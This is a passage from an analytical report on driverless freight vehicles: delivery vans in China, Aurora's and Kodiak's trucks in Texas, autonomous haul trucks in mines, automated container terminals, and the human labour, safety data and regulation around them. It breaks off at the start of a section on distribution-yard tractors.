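The effect on couriers is more mixed. A van that brings parcels to the neighbourhood station can save a courier the trip to the hub and leave more time for deliveries, which helps anyone paid by the parcel. But companies could respond by hiring fewer couriers or cutting the rate per parcel. The clearest losers are the people who used to drive between hubs and stations. Neolix presents its vans as an answer to driver shortages, and few people will miss the job where nobody wants it, but the vans replace workers where drivers are plentiful.

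### How far the Chinese figures can bear comparison

Waymo prepares its own California filings, so the state's robotaxi data are not audited either. Their advantage is that the state decides what a company must report and requires the same figures every quarter, including unflattering ones such as the share of miles driven without a passenger.

The Chinese figures come mostly from announcements to investors and customers, and companies can change what they include. Baidu switched from reporting ride totals to reporting percentages in a year when its largest disruption interrupted service in a major city. The switch may have an innocent reason, but outsiders cannot tell. Baidu also warns that its operating data come from unaudited internal records and that actual results "may differ materially".

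Pony.ai and WeRide sell shares in the United States and Hong Kong, so they risk legal trouble if they report robotaxis that don't exist. Their fleet counts are therefore probably accurate, although they may include cars that have a safety driver or lack a permit. Neolix is not publicly traded, so its figure of 30,000 vans is harder to check. The order of magnitude is still plausible, because Xinhua's count for Qingdao is close to Neolix's own count for the city.

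Safety figures are harder to compare. Baidu reports one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million driverless kilometres, which implies about 16 in total by the end of June, but it gives no rate for human drivers on the same streets. Waymo publishes such a rate for its own cities, along with its method.

The biggest gap in the data needed to judge how independently these vehicles operate is staffing. Baidu's third-quarter results do not include the number of remote assistants, so they cannot be used for a comparison with Waymo's 43 cars per agent. Neolix's headline figures cover vans, cities and kilometres but not the staff who monitor the vans. In Malaysia, Zelos's local partner is tracking its van's trips and interventions from a remote operations centre during a six-month trial, so driverless vans can need remote staff as well as people to load them. A fleet of 30,000 vans would need 750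 remote workers on duty at a time if each covered 40 vans, or 75 if each covered 400.

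## Driverless trucks on Texas highways

Highway trucks are harder to automate than China's delivery vans, partly because they drive faster. Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, hauls full trailers between cities at highway speed. It had planned to start without drivers by the end of 2024, according to ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* (2024), but did not begin until April 2025, between Dallas and Houston. By the end of June 2026, its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles (Aurora, 2026), almost all of them with somebody sitting in the cab.

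### The observer in the cab

A couple of weeks after the launch, the truck maker Paccar, which owns Kenworth and Peterbilt, asked Aurora to bring observers back, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Trucking Dive (2025) reported that Paccar was concerned about prototype parts in its trucks. Aurora still counted the miles as driverless because the observers had no duty to drive.

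An observer in the cab can notice a smell of burning, talk to a police officer or set out warning triangles. An empty cab has nobody to do these things, so miles driven with an observer are good evidence about the software but weaker evidence about whether a truck can travel alone.

| Date | Driverless miles since launch | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 50,000 | |
| October 2025 | over 100,000 | 5 |
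| January 2026 | 250,000 | |
| June 2026 | nearly 440,000 | |
| July 2026 | | 25 |

The totals combine miles with an observer and miles with an empty cab, but the early figures allow a rough split. Land Line's *Aurora plans to expand routes* (2025) gives a total of 50,000 miles as of September 2025, an average of about 2,500 a week. At that rate, the trucks would have driven around 5,000 miles in the two weeks with empty cabs, or about 1 percent of the June 2026 total.

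Aurora avoided Paccar's request by buying trucks from another maker, International, and having the engineering firm Roush fit them with its system. It launched these second-generation trucks in July 2026 "without a person behind the wheel". That phrase could allow for a person in another seat, but Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reports that Aurora had confirmed in February that the trucks would carry neither an operator nor an observer. Paccar's chief executive said in July that his company did not plan to take drivers out yet.

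If Aurora kept up its early 2026 pace, it would have passed half a million driverless miles in August. An observer would still have been on board for most of those miles, because only "a handful" of the 25 trucks running in late July were the new trucks.

### Routes, hours and weather

Aurora added night driving in August 2025 and a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso in October, though it was still validating the return trip. In February 2026, it announced that it had tripled its network to ten routes (Aurora, 2026). The release lists only five pairs of cities, so the company appears to count each direction separately. Aurora was still aiming for driverless validation between one of those pairs, Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, according to MarketBeat's *Aurora Innovation Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

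The longest route, about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix, shows why carriers are interested. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off. At an average of 60 mph, the trip takes:

1,000 miles ÷ 60 mph ≈ 17 hours of driving

17 hours + 10 hours of rest = 27 hours for one human driver

A truck that didn't have to stop for a driver to rest would cut transit time by about 37 percent, somewhat less than the "nearly in half" that Aurora claims.

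The saving disappears if the person in the truck has to rest too. An inspection specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors and companies, told Overdrive that the driving limits would apply to a safety driver but not to an observer who never touches the controls. Aurora agreed that its observers were exempt from those limits, but they still had to follow the rules on working hours because they hold commercial licences, and they needed lunch and toilet breaks.

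In Aurora's own model of the Phoenix route, a human driver makes three trips a week and the company's system makes eight, according to VnExpress' *Aurora mở rộng tuyến xe tải tự hành đến Texas* (2025). The eight trips bring in $16,400, or about $2.05 a mile, and the profit margin rises from 3 to 10 percent. On those figures, the truck's weekly profit would grow from about $185 to $1,640.

Aurora's actual fleet has driven much less than the model assumes. Between January and June 2026, it added about 190,000 driverless miles, or 8,000 to 9,000 a week, while the model assumes 8,000 miles a week for a single truck. Aurora's total excludes supervised work that some of its trucks were doing, but the gap is still large.

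In 2025, rain, fog, wind and other bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time. The company says its February software can drive through rain, fog and wind. It did not mention snow or ice, which are rare in southern Texas but would matter a great deal further north.

### Two hundred trucks by the end of 2026

Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of 2026, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026), but it is unlikely to reach that number. The latest count, from late July, was 25 trucks in operation, including some older ones with observers.

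Supply delays and quality checks on components slowed assembly at Aurora's manufacturing partners, according to finanzen.at's summary of the October call with investors (*Aurora*, 2026). Aurora had expected to have 20 to 25 of the new trucks running by the end of September. Four weeks later, it had more than 20 trucks built and "about to be added to the fleet", so it probably missed the target.

Aurora hoped to reach 20 new trucks a week in early December. Starting generously, with all 25 older and newer trucks still running:

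25 running + 20 ready + (4 weeks × 20) = 125 trucks

The factory would have to finish the remaining 75 trucks in November, at about 17 a week, before production had reached its planned speed. Each truck also needs testing before it carries freight. A year-end fleet of 100 to 150 seems more plausible, and even that depends on the factory meeting its December target.

In October 2025, Aurora had five driverless trucks and expected to have ten by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

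Aurora's revenue is also small. The company took in $3 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $234 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). It made about $6 million in the first nine months, after originally forecasting $14 to $16 million for the whole year. Much of the revenue probably comes from trucks with safety drivers. At $2.05 a mile, driverless trips in the first half of the year would have earned around $390,000, or about an eighth of the $3 million Aurora reported for those six months.

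Aurora's target for 2030 is 30,000 trucks. According to Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Charger Logistics and Hirschbach Motor Lines have each agreed to take 500, with deliveries to Charger in 2027 and 2028. Together, the two agreements cover about 3 percent of the target. To reach tens of thousands of trucks, Aurora is relying on third-generation hardware, which should enter production in the second half of 2027.

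A comparison with all American trucking puts these numbers in proportion. Combination trucks, which are tractors pulling trailers, drive roughly 190 billion miles a year in the United States by the Federal Highway Administration's count. All of Aurora's driverless miles up to June 2026, which took 14 months, come to:

440,000 ÷ 190 billion ≈ 0.0002 percent

That is about one mile in every 430,000. If Aurora put 30,000 trucks on the road and each drove the 8,000 miles a week in its model, they would cover about 12.5 billion miles a year, or 6 to 7 percent of the national total.

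### Kodiak and other operators

Kodiak, Aurora's main American rival, first removed people from its trucks on private roads. Since around the end of 2024, it has supplied trucks that carry sand for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of West Texas and New Mexico. Drilling companies pump the sand into wells to hold open cracks in the rock. The trucks run with nobody on board, but on private oilfield roads where traffic is much lighter and slower than on an interstate.

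By the end of September 2025, Kodiak's system had driven over 3 million autonomous miles and delivered over 10,000 loads, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. The mileage looks far better than Aurora's, but it includes highway miles with a safety driver, so the two fleets can't be compared properly until Kodiak separately reports its highway miles with an empty cab. Kodiak planned to start driverless long-haul service in the second half of 2026, and in October its founder talked about prioritising highway work, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026).

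Volvo has started a commercial freight service in Texas with trucks that use Aurora's system, but it does not plan to run them without drivers until the first quarter of 2027. Bot Auto and Waabi are also developing highway trucks, while Gatik focuses on smaller trucks that repeat short routes between warehouses and shops. In China, Pony.ai has worked on convoys in which a person rides in the first truck and driverless trucks follow, so each convoy still needs one person on the road.

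### Why highway trucking is technically different

A loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes), about twenty times as much as a car, and takes longer to stop. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 140 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with about 85 metres for the car in the earlier comparison. If a wet road halves that braking rate, the truck's stopping distance doubles to 280 metres. Hard braking can also shift the load or make the trailer swing round towards the cab, so changing lanes early is often safer.

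This is why truck developers want sensors with a very long range. Aurora's newest lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, has a range of 1 kilometre. The company says this gives its system more than 34 seconds of reaction time, which is how long a truck takes to cover the distance at 65 mph:

1,000 metres ÷ 29 metres per second ≈ 34 seconds

But the truck has to start braking about 140 metres before the object to stop in time, so its software has closer to 30 seconds to decide. It has less time when something blocks the laser, as on a bend, behind a hill or in dense traffic.

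Changing trailers is another difficulty. A robotaxi is the same vehicle every day, but a tractor may pull a heavy refrigerated trailer in the morning and a nearly empty one in the afternoon, and the two brake, turn and react to wind differently. Aurora says adapting its system to a sand trailer took minimal work. Kodiak has hauled double trailers for industrial customers.

The hardest problem may be finding a safe place to stop. A robotaxi with a fault can usually pull up at the kerb or stop in a slow lane. A truck and trailer more than 20 metres long need a wide shoulder, which bridges and construction zones often lack. Stopping in a traffic lane on an interstate at night could itself cause a crash. A driverless truck therefore needs backup brakes, steering and power so that it can keep going until it reaches a safe spot.

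Construction zones, which got Waymo's cars barred from California's freeways, are also a risk for trucks, even on the few fixed routes Aurora uses.

### One load from Dallas to Houston

Take a trailer of packaged food that travels from a Dallas warehouse to one in Houston, about 240 miles away. In a terminal-to-terminal service, the driverless truck covers only the stretch between two depots near the highway. People do most of the rest:

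| Task | Who does it | Guessed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Load the trailer and secure the cargo | Warehouse workers | 1–2 |
| Drive the trailer to the Dallas terminal | Local driver | 0.5–1 |
| Couple the trailer, then uncouple it in Houston | Terminal workers | 0.5–0.75 |
| Inspect tyres, brakes, lights and sensors | Trained inspector | 0.5–1 |
| Fuel the truck | Terminal or truck-stop staff | 0.25–0.5 |
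| Drive to Houston | Nobody | 0 |
| Drive the trailer to the Houston warehouse | Local driver | 0.5–1 |
| Unload | Warehouse workers | 1–2 |
| **Total** | | **about 4–8** |

After the tractor backs under the trailer, a worker connects the air hoses and the electrical cable, checks that the coupling has locked, and raises the legs that held up the front of the trailer.

The drive to Houston takes about four hours, so the driverless truck removes a third to a half of the labour in this example. On the Phoenix route, with 17 hours of driving and similar work at each end, the truck would remove two-thirds to four-fifths. The saving is greatest on long routes, as with China's delivery vans.

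Problems on the road also require people. If a tyre bursts, the truck pulls over and a mechanic or tow truck has to go to it, which may take hours in West Texas. Aurora's remote staff cannot drive it. A police officer who stops the truck has no driver to question and must deal with the company's staff by phone, and may also want to check the load or the paperwork.

Aurora is trying to remove some of these tasks and hand others to existing workers. In its fuelling pilots, the truck drives itself to the pump and truck-stop staff fill the tank. As of July, Aurora was still testing fuelling stops and weigh stations under supervision.

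Aurora also wants its trucks to drive directly to customers, which would eliminate the two local drives. The best example is a sand route for Detmar Logistics, between Midland and a mine at Monahans in West Texas. According to Aurora (2025), the truck positions itself under an overhead silo and sand falls into the trailer, so loading needs very little labour. Detmar committed to using 30 trucks in 2026, each for more than 20 hours a day. Food on pallets will be much harder to load this way.

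### Warning triangles and the law

One of the longest legal disputes over driverless trucks concerns the reflective triangles that drivers must put out when they stop on the shoulder. On a divided highway, federal rules give the driver ten minutes to place three of them, about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A truck with no one aboard cannot do this, so Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

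The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, first refused, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency granted a renewable three-month waiver. A year later, it gave a broader exemption to carriers that run Level 4 trucks.

Beacons start flashing at once, and nobody has to walk along the edge of a highway to set them up. But a triangle 200 feet back can warn drivers before they come round a bend, and a beacon on the cab is at the opposite end of the truck from traffic approaching behind. Aurora says it showed that its beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles. The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, told the FMCSA that an exemption would amount to "regulatory malpractice" and complained about how little information it had. The best way to settle the matter would be to publish how often other vehicles hit, or nearly hit,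 stopped trucks with each kind of warning.

Federal law does not require a truck to have a human driver on board, and a company does not need federal approval of its driving system before launch. States decide whether driverless trucks may use their roads. Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and a 2025 law also requires state authorisation.

California has been much slower. It issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, had sued to have the new rules repealed. A test permit does not authorise a commercial driverless service, so a load from Dallas to Los Angeles still needs a driver in California.

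### Drivers and carriers

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, wants the federal government to require testing and publish data on safety and crashes. In a letter quoted in Land Line's *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas* (2025), the association wrote that reporting is now mostly voluntary and leaves truckers "in the dark". Its president, Todd Spencer, accuses the FMCSA of putting technology profits ahead of highway safety and truckers' livelihoods. OOIDA's members have a financial reason to object because they compete with driverless trucks for work, but Aurora's published safety record is too limited to show that their concerns are unfounded.

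Aurora reports no collisions that it attributes to its system. Yet the standard statistical limit for a record with no events allows a true rate of up to:

3 ÷ 0.44 million miles ≈ 6.8 collisions per million miles

Human-driven large trucks are in roughly 1.5 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Aurora's trucks could be several times safer or several times more dangerous than human-driven ones. Aurora also excludes collisions that it blames on others, whereas Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. More miles would narrow that range of possibilities, but checking whether Aurora assigns blame fairly would require independent data.

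Carriers that have signed contracts are more enthusiastic. Detmar's chief executive expects nearly continuous operation to help him serve oil companies that work day and night. Value Truck, which hauls freight across the Mexican border, plans to give Aurora its long routes while its own drivers concentrate on local freight, according to Aurora. These carriers' views come mainly from Aurora's press releases, which are unlikely to include carriers with doubts.

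Value Truck's plan may suit drivers who would rather sleep at home, but it is bad for owner-operators who are paid by the mile for long-distance trips. This is especially true if a competing driverless truck can make eight trips to Phoenix in the time a human driver makes three.

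## Haul trucks in open-pit mines and vehicles in container ports

Driverless trucks were hauling rock in mines long before Aurora ran one on a highway. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of mining machines, began selling its driverless haulage system in 2008, according to Pitts. A few container terminals began using driverless vehicles earlier, in the 1990s. Mines and container terminals are closed sites, where one operator controls who and what may enter.

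### How a mine runs trucks without drivers

A haul truck carries rock from a digging machine to a crusher or a dump, drives back empty and starts again. To automate this cycle, surveyors first map the roads, junctions, loading points and dumps. Each truck finds its position by satellite. Dispatch software gives it a destination and permission to use the next stretch of road, and the truck steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. The truck has lasers and radar at both ends, so if a rock falls off one truck, the next one detects it and stops.

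The trucks work inside a restricted area, which the international standard calls an autonomous operating zone, according to NSW Resources' *Autonomous mobile mining plant guideline*. People can drive there only in vehicles that broadcast their position. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a ride through Greater Nammuldi, Rio Tinto's iron-ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. At the gate, the driver logged on to the system and a controller confirmed by radio that the car was visible. The software then placed a virtual bubble around the car, and the trucks slowed or stopped to keep clear of it. A screen in the car showed where each truck was about to go. Every vehicle has a red button that can stop the system.

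*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum (2015), suggests that mines consider separate roads for cars and other light vehicles. It also says that a system should shut down safely if part of it fails, and that a driverless mine should be at least as safe as an ordinary one even when the trucks lose contact with the control room.

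### Fleet counts by country and maker

The data firm GlobalData publishes a count every July:

| July | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

China's fleet of autonomous trucks grew nearly sevenfold in two years, while the fleet in the rest of the world grew by about a fifth. The 2025 forecast was close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, but the count passed that within a year. In July 2025, Australia had 1,024 trucks, Canada 344 and Chile 208. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Mining Technology, and those for 2026 from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*.

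Two Chinese makers, Tonly and LGMG, have also overtaken the older suppliers. In July 2025, the American company Caterpillar led, followed by Komatsu, Tonly and LGMG, according to GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025). A year later, Tonly led, followed by LGMG, Komatsu and Caterpillar, with two more Chinese companies, XCMG and Yutong, in fifth and sixth place.

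These totals include "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have a driver, so the number running without one is lower. They also count small and large trucks equally. The trucks at Greater Nammuldi carry 300 tonnes each, while those at Yimin, a large Chinese coal mine, carry 90. China has two-thirds of the trucks, but its share of the rock moved by driverless trucks is therefore probably well below that.

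GlobalData's count may also miss some vehicles. EACON, a Chinese supplier of driverless systems, says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks worldwide, according to Skillings. That would be more than half of GlobalData's world total. Sources also differ on how many driverless trucks Rio Tinto has in the Pilbara. The BBC gives more than 360, Mining Technology gives 305, and Pitts gives "more than 130".

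### Greater Nammuldi

Greater Nammuldi has more than 50 driverless trucks, and a few trucks with drivers work in a separate part of the mine. Controllers supervise the driverless trucks from a centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, which also covers Rio Tinto's 16 other Pilbara iron-ore mines and its driverless trains. Each controller supervises about 25 trucks, so about two could supervise the mine's whole driverless fleet.

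Yet around 400 people are on site at any one time. They fly in, work for four to eight days and fly home. To estimate how many more there would be with drivers, suppose that each truck needs one driver for a 12-hour day shift and another for the night:

50 trucks × 2 drivers = 100 drivers on site

100 ÷ (400 + 100) = 20 percent

On these assumptions, driverless trucks have cut the number of people at the mine by about a fifth. Rio Tinto also saves on flights, meals and lodging for the drivers it no longer needs, which matters because the mine is two hours by air from the nearest big city.

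Matthew Holcz, who runs the company's Pilbara mines, estimates that automation has raised productivity by about 15 percent. The trucks don't stop for breaks or shift changes, and they can go faster when fewer people are driving nearby. If the whole gain came from extra working time, a truck with a driver would have to lose about three hours a day to breaks and handovers:

24 hours ÷ 1.15 ≈ 21 hours

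That is plausible, but the 15 percent is the company's own estimate. Observers put Rio Tinto's spending on automation at several billion dollars, though the company has not disclosed the figure, so outsiders cannot tell how profitable the gain has been.

### Yimin

In May 2025, the state-owned power company China Huaneng put 100 electric trucks into service at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. The trucks have no cab, so nobody can get in and drive one when the software fails. The mine can produce 35 million tonnes of coal a year, and winter temperatures there fall as low as –48.5°C.

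Trials at the Yimin mine began in 2020 with converted diesel trucks, according to Huawei's *North China's Yimin Mine deploys world's first fleet of 100 5G-A connected* (2025). Huawei, which supplies the network and driving software, says the driverless trucks were at first 87 percent as productive as human drivers and had reached 120 percent by 2024. Nine electric trucks then moved 1.3 million cubic metres of earth before the full fleet arrived. Huawei has an interest in favourable figures, but it also reported the early shortfall, which makes them somewhat more believable.

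Huawei's *World's First Fleet of 100 5G-A Autonomous Electric Mining Trucks* reports that the trucks can travel at 50 km/h and reliably detect objects up to 40 metres away in heavy snow, sandstorms or darkness. Braking at 3 metres per second squared on firm ground, a truck at full speed would stop in about 32 metres. If snow halved the braking rate, it would need 64 metres, so it would have to slow to below 40 km/h to stop within the distance it can see. Bad weather therefore reduces output even when the trucks keep running.

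Four teams of drivers used to keep Yimin's trucks running around the clock. With one driver per truck on each team, a hundred trucks would need 400 drivers. Huawei does not report how many drivers the mine replaced, or how many people it hired to look after the new fleet. The mine plans to expand to more than 300 trucks.

### Who still works in the pit

Removing the drivers leaves most of a mine's other jobs in place:

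| Work | Who does it now | What machines have taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch and monitoring | Controllers, often far away | Routing and most traffic decisions |
| Loading | Excavator and loader operators | Komatsu and Caterpillar are developing machines without operators |
| Road upkeep | Grader, bulldozer and water-cart drivers | One driverless water cart, on trial at Greater Nammuldi |
| Drilling blast holes | Drillers, some working remotely | Nearly 40 driverless drills at Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines |
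| Blasting | Crews who fill the holes with explosives and wire them up | Little |
| Energy | Refuellers | Yimin's stations swap a battery in about six minutes |
| Tyres and repairs | Fitters, mechanics and electricians | Fault alerts, but little of the physical work |
| Maps, sensors and radio network | Surveyors and technicians | Some updates to the map |
| Recovery | Crews who fetch stopped trucks | Little |

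Many of these workers have to enter the zone where the trucks run. Under the Western Australian code, mine planners should therefore consider in advance how to handle fuel deliveries, broken-down trucks and the vehicles that bring explosives to the blast holes.

Rio Tinto says nobody has lost a job because of automation. Some truck drivers became controllers, and others learned to operate excavators or moved to mines that still use drivers. Jess Cowie, a former driller, now runs driverless drills from Perth, away from the dust and closer to her family. But a company can avoid layoffs and still hire fewer people. Shane Roulstone, who coordinates an alliance of mining unions in the Pilbara, expects job losses eventually, as openings for redeployed workers run out.

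### Collisions and lost signals

A driverless truck and a water cart collided at one mine, leaving the cart's driver with minor injuries and the truck badly damaged. PACE Today reported that the mine had weak procedures for planning roads and assigning them in the control system. The cart had a screen that showed the trucks' planned paths, but its driver did not know what the truck was about to do.

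Robin Burgess-Limerick, a professor at the University of Queensland, has studied incidents that mines reported to regulators. He told the BBC that driverless trucks have lost their grip on wet roads, and that poorly designed screens have left field workers unaware of what was happening around them. Controllers can have too much to do, and workers can come to trust the trucks so much that they take risks near them. He still calls the overall improvement in safety a "step change".

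Network failures are harder to count. The code lists lost, delayed and hacked communications among the risks a mine should plan for. But its guide to incident reporting requires a mine to report a truck that fails to stop on command, but not one that fails to start. A truck that lost its signal and stayed parked would probably not have to be reported. Official incident records are therefore an unreliable measure of how often people have to go out and get a truck moving again. The BBC's reporter saw a couple of trucks stopped simply by a rough road.

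### One container through an automated terminal

Several workers still handle a container at a highly automated port. At Yangshan Phase 4, in Shanghai, unloading begins when dockworkers called lashers climb aboard the ship and remove the steel rods that hold the container stacks to the deck.

A large crane on the quay then unloads the container in two stages. Its first trolley lifts the container off the ship and sets it on a platform built into the crane. Software controls most of this movement, but an operator in an office watches through cameras and can guide the crane. On the platform, workers remove the twist-locks, steel fittings that lock a container's corners to the container below. A second trolley then automatically lowers the container onto a driverless vehicle.

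The vehicle drives to the yard, where an automatic crane stacks the container. Fences keep people out of this part of the terminal. Days later, a lorry arrives to collect the container. Cameras and radio tags at the gate identify the lorry, and the yard crane brings the container over. A remote operator may guide the container for the last few inches, because each driver parks slightly differently. The driver then takes it away on the public road.

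Handling twist-locks is the easier of the two manual jobs to automate, because the crane brings every container to the same platform. Lashing is much harder because the rods are heavy and sit at different heights, and the layout varies from ship to ship. Ships also belong to shipping lines, so a terminal cannot redesign their decks to suit its robots.

### How widely ports have automated

In *Port Infrastructure* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress, compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones. It counted a port if at least one of its terminals used the equipment:

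| Equipment | US ports | Foreign ports |
|---|---|---|
| Automated yard cranes | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Driverless vehicles that carry containers | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Remotely operated quay cranes | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

According to CBS News, only three American terminals are fully automated, meaning that machines both stack the containers and carry them between the quay and the yard. All three are in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

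Worldwide, 76 container terminals had some automated equipment in 2025, or 9 percent of the main terminals, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025*. The automated terminals are larger than average and cover 14.7 percent of total terminal area. At 50 of them, the automated equipment is mainly cranes in the stacking yard. There were 62 automated terminals in late 2021, according to PortEconomics' *Container terminal automation*, so the total grew by about a quarter in four years, while the world's fleet of driverless haul trucks grew by almost half in a single year.

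Cost probably explains much of this difference. A mine can convert its trucks a few at a time, while a port may have to close a terminal and rebuild it. Operators told GAO that automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be nearly worn out. One person estimated that to have a chance of earning back the investment, a terminal must handle the equivalent of at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year, which is more than most American ports do.

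### Whether automated terminals are more productive

The evidence suggests that automated terminals are usually no faster than conventional ones. In 2021 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, compared terminals around the world in *Container Port Automation*. The report concluded that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). A port's size, location and organisation mattered more than automation. Automated terminals spent less on labour but more on equipment, so whether they saved money overall depended heavily on local wages.

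GAO reached a less definite conclusion three years later. It found too few studies published since 2018 to support broad claims, so it relied on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators, unions and other organisations. Such interviews can show what has happened at particular terminals but not what happens on average. Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines after several years, which they had not expected. Another, which had spent ten years rebuilding its terminal, said it had doubled its capacity and become the most productive terminal in the country, although its machines broke down more often than conventional ones.

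The two reports also disagree about ports where containers mostly move from one ship to another. GAO's interviewees thought these ports suited automation because the work is simpler, and Singapore gave this as a reason for automating. The International Transport Forum thought they suited it less, because their traffic rises and falls more sharply and a terminal can call in extra dockworkers more easily than extra cranes. Both could be right, since simple work is easier to automate but unpredictable traffic makes the equipment harder to pay for. Singapore's port may be large enough to keep its cranes busy anyway.

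Later research has not found the missing gains. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Independent study by CENIT warns of problems with automation* reports that CENIT, a transport research centre, found no improvement from full automation. The federation was one of two dockworkers' organisations that commissioned the study, so its account calls for some caution. But ECTRI's *Automated container terminals promise greater efficiency* reports that a CENIT review of academic research and industry data also found reduced productivity. CENIT expects better technology to solve the problem in time.

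Terminal operators are happier with the results. In the PortEconomics survey, operators of 32 of the 62 automated terminals said why they had automated and what they had gained. They reported somewhat larger savings on labour than they had expected, fewer disruptions from labour disputes and shorter waits for lorries, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation*. These answers may be too favourable, because managers have reason to defend an expensive decision and the operators who did not answer may have had worse experiences.

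Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what "productive" means. Studies of speed usually look at how many containers a crane moves in an hour. Automation cuts the labour needed for each quay crane by 50 to 60 percent, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*. Suppose that an automated crane moves 10 percent fewer containers with 55 percent fewer workers:

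0.90 ÷ 0.45 = 2

Output per worker would double even though ships waited longer, so this terminal's owner could reasonably call it better while shipping lines called it worse. The true gain in output per worker would be smaller if the labour figure left out the technicians who maintain the machines.

Most of the labour saving comes from the vehicles. The conventional crew in that comparison includes 15 people: eight tractor drivers, four people directing traffic under the crane, two crane operators and a signaller.

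### Dockworkers' contracts

Union contracts limit automation in American ports more than the technology does. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. The contract that followed runs until 2030. It bars equipment that works with no human involvement and allows partly automated equipment only with staffing guarantees.

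The West Coast union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, which helps explain why all three fully automated terminals are in California. The union has since argued that automation badly hurt workers. A study it commissioned found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 650, according to SupplyChainBrain. But one American operator told GAO that expanding onto new land with automated cranes had created hundreds of jobs, because the terminal handled more containers. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* notes that changes in trade can outweigh the effect of automation, which makes either claim hard to test.

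Some contracts also set a minimum number of workers or reserve certain tasks for union members. At some automated gates, for instance, a clerk checks the lorry and container numbers that cameras have read. The clerk's presence does not prove that the readings need checking, because the contract may require it. A job is more likely to be necessary if it also exists at terminals without such a contract. Lashing is one such job, since Chinese terminals with driverless vehicles still need lashers.

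### What a closed site makes easier

A mine or port operator can remove many of the problems that Waymo and Aurora face on public roads. The operator decides who may enter, trains them and makes their vehicles broadcast their position. It also builds the roads to suit the trucks and keeps speeds low. A truck that stops in the wrong place delays production but does not block a city street. Kodiak's oilfield trucks also benefit from running on private roads.

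At road works, Waymo's cars had to recognise cones that someone else had put out that evening. A mine operator closes its own roads and can update the map before the next truck arrives. This makes the driving easier, but more depends on keeping the map accurate, and the water-cart collision happened at a mine that managed its road assignments badly. Weather also affects closed sites. Rain makes haul roads slippery, and fog can obscure the view from the cameras on a remotely operated crane when a person in the cab might still see.

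Closed sites have eliminated much less of the physical work around the vehicles. One terminal in Rotterdam began automating in the early 1990s, yet almost thirty years later the International Transport Forum found no terminal anywhere with fully automatic quay cranes. Rio Tinto has used driverless trucks since the late 2000s and still has hundreds of people working at a single mine. Both operators had strong reasons to automate further, because it is expensive to pay dockers in Rotterdam or fly fitters to the Pilbara.

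This record supports Lee's expectation that people will keep doing the awkward tasks that automation leaves over, though those tasks make up far more of the job here than the 1 to 5 percent he predicts. Cotra could answer that capable general-purpose robots didn't exist in those decades, and that a robot able to change a tyre or remove a lashing rod would spread quickly through sites that already use automatic dispatch. Mines would be a good place to look for early signs of that spread, because they have no public traffic and housing workers there is expensive.

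## Yards, airports, farms and factory sites

Warehouse yards and farms are closed sites, like mines, but they have much less money to prepare for driverless vehicles. A mine can spread the cost of automation over dozens of large trucks that run day and night. A yard may have only a few tractors, and a farm may use its sprayer for a few weeks a year.

### Distribution yards

A distribution yard is the parking area around a large warehouse. Long-distance drivers leave their trailers there, and short, stubby yard tractors shuttle the trailers between parking spaces and loading docks. More than 50,000 vehicles do this work in the United States, according to Andrew Smith, the founder of Outrider, who is quoted in Vision Systems Design's *Colorado company develops autonomous freight yard solution*. Outrider, based in Colorado, builds a driverless system for yard tractors. It moves a trailer in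 four steps:

1. The tractor's cameras read trailer numbers and record empty spaces whenever it crosses the yard, so the software usually knows where each trailer is.
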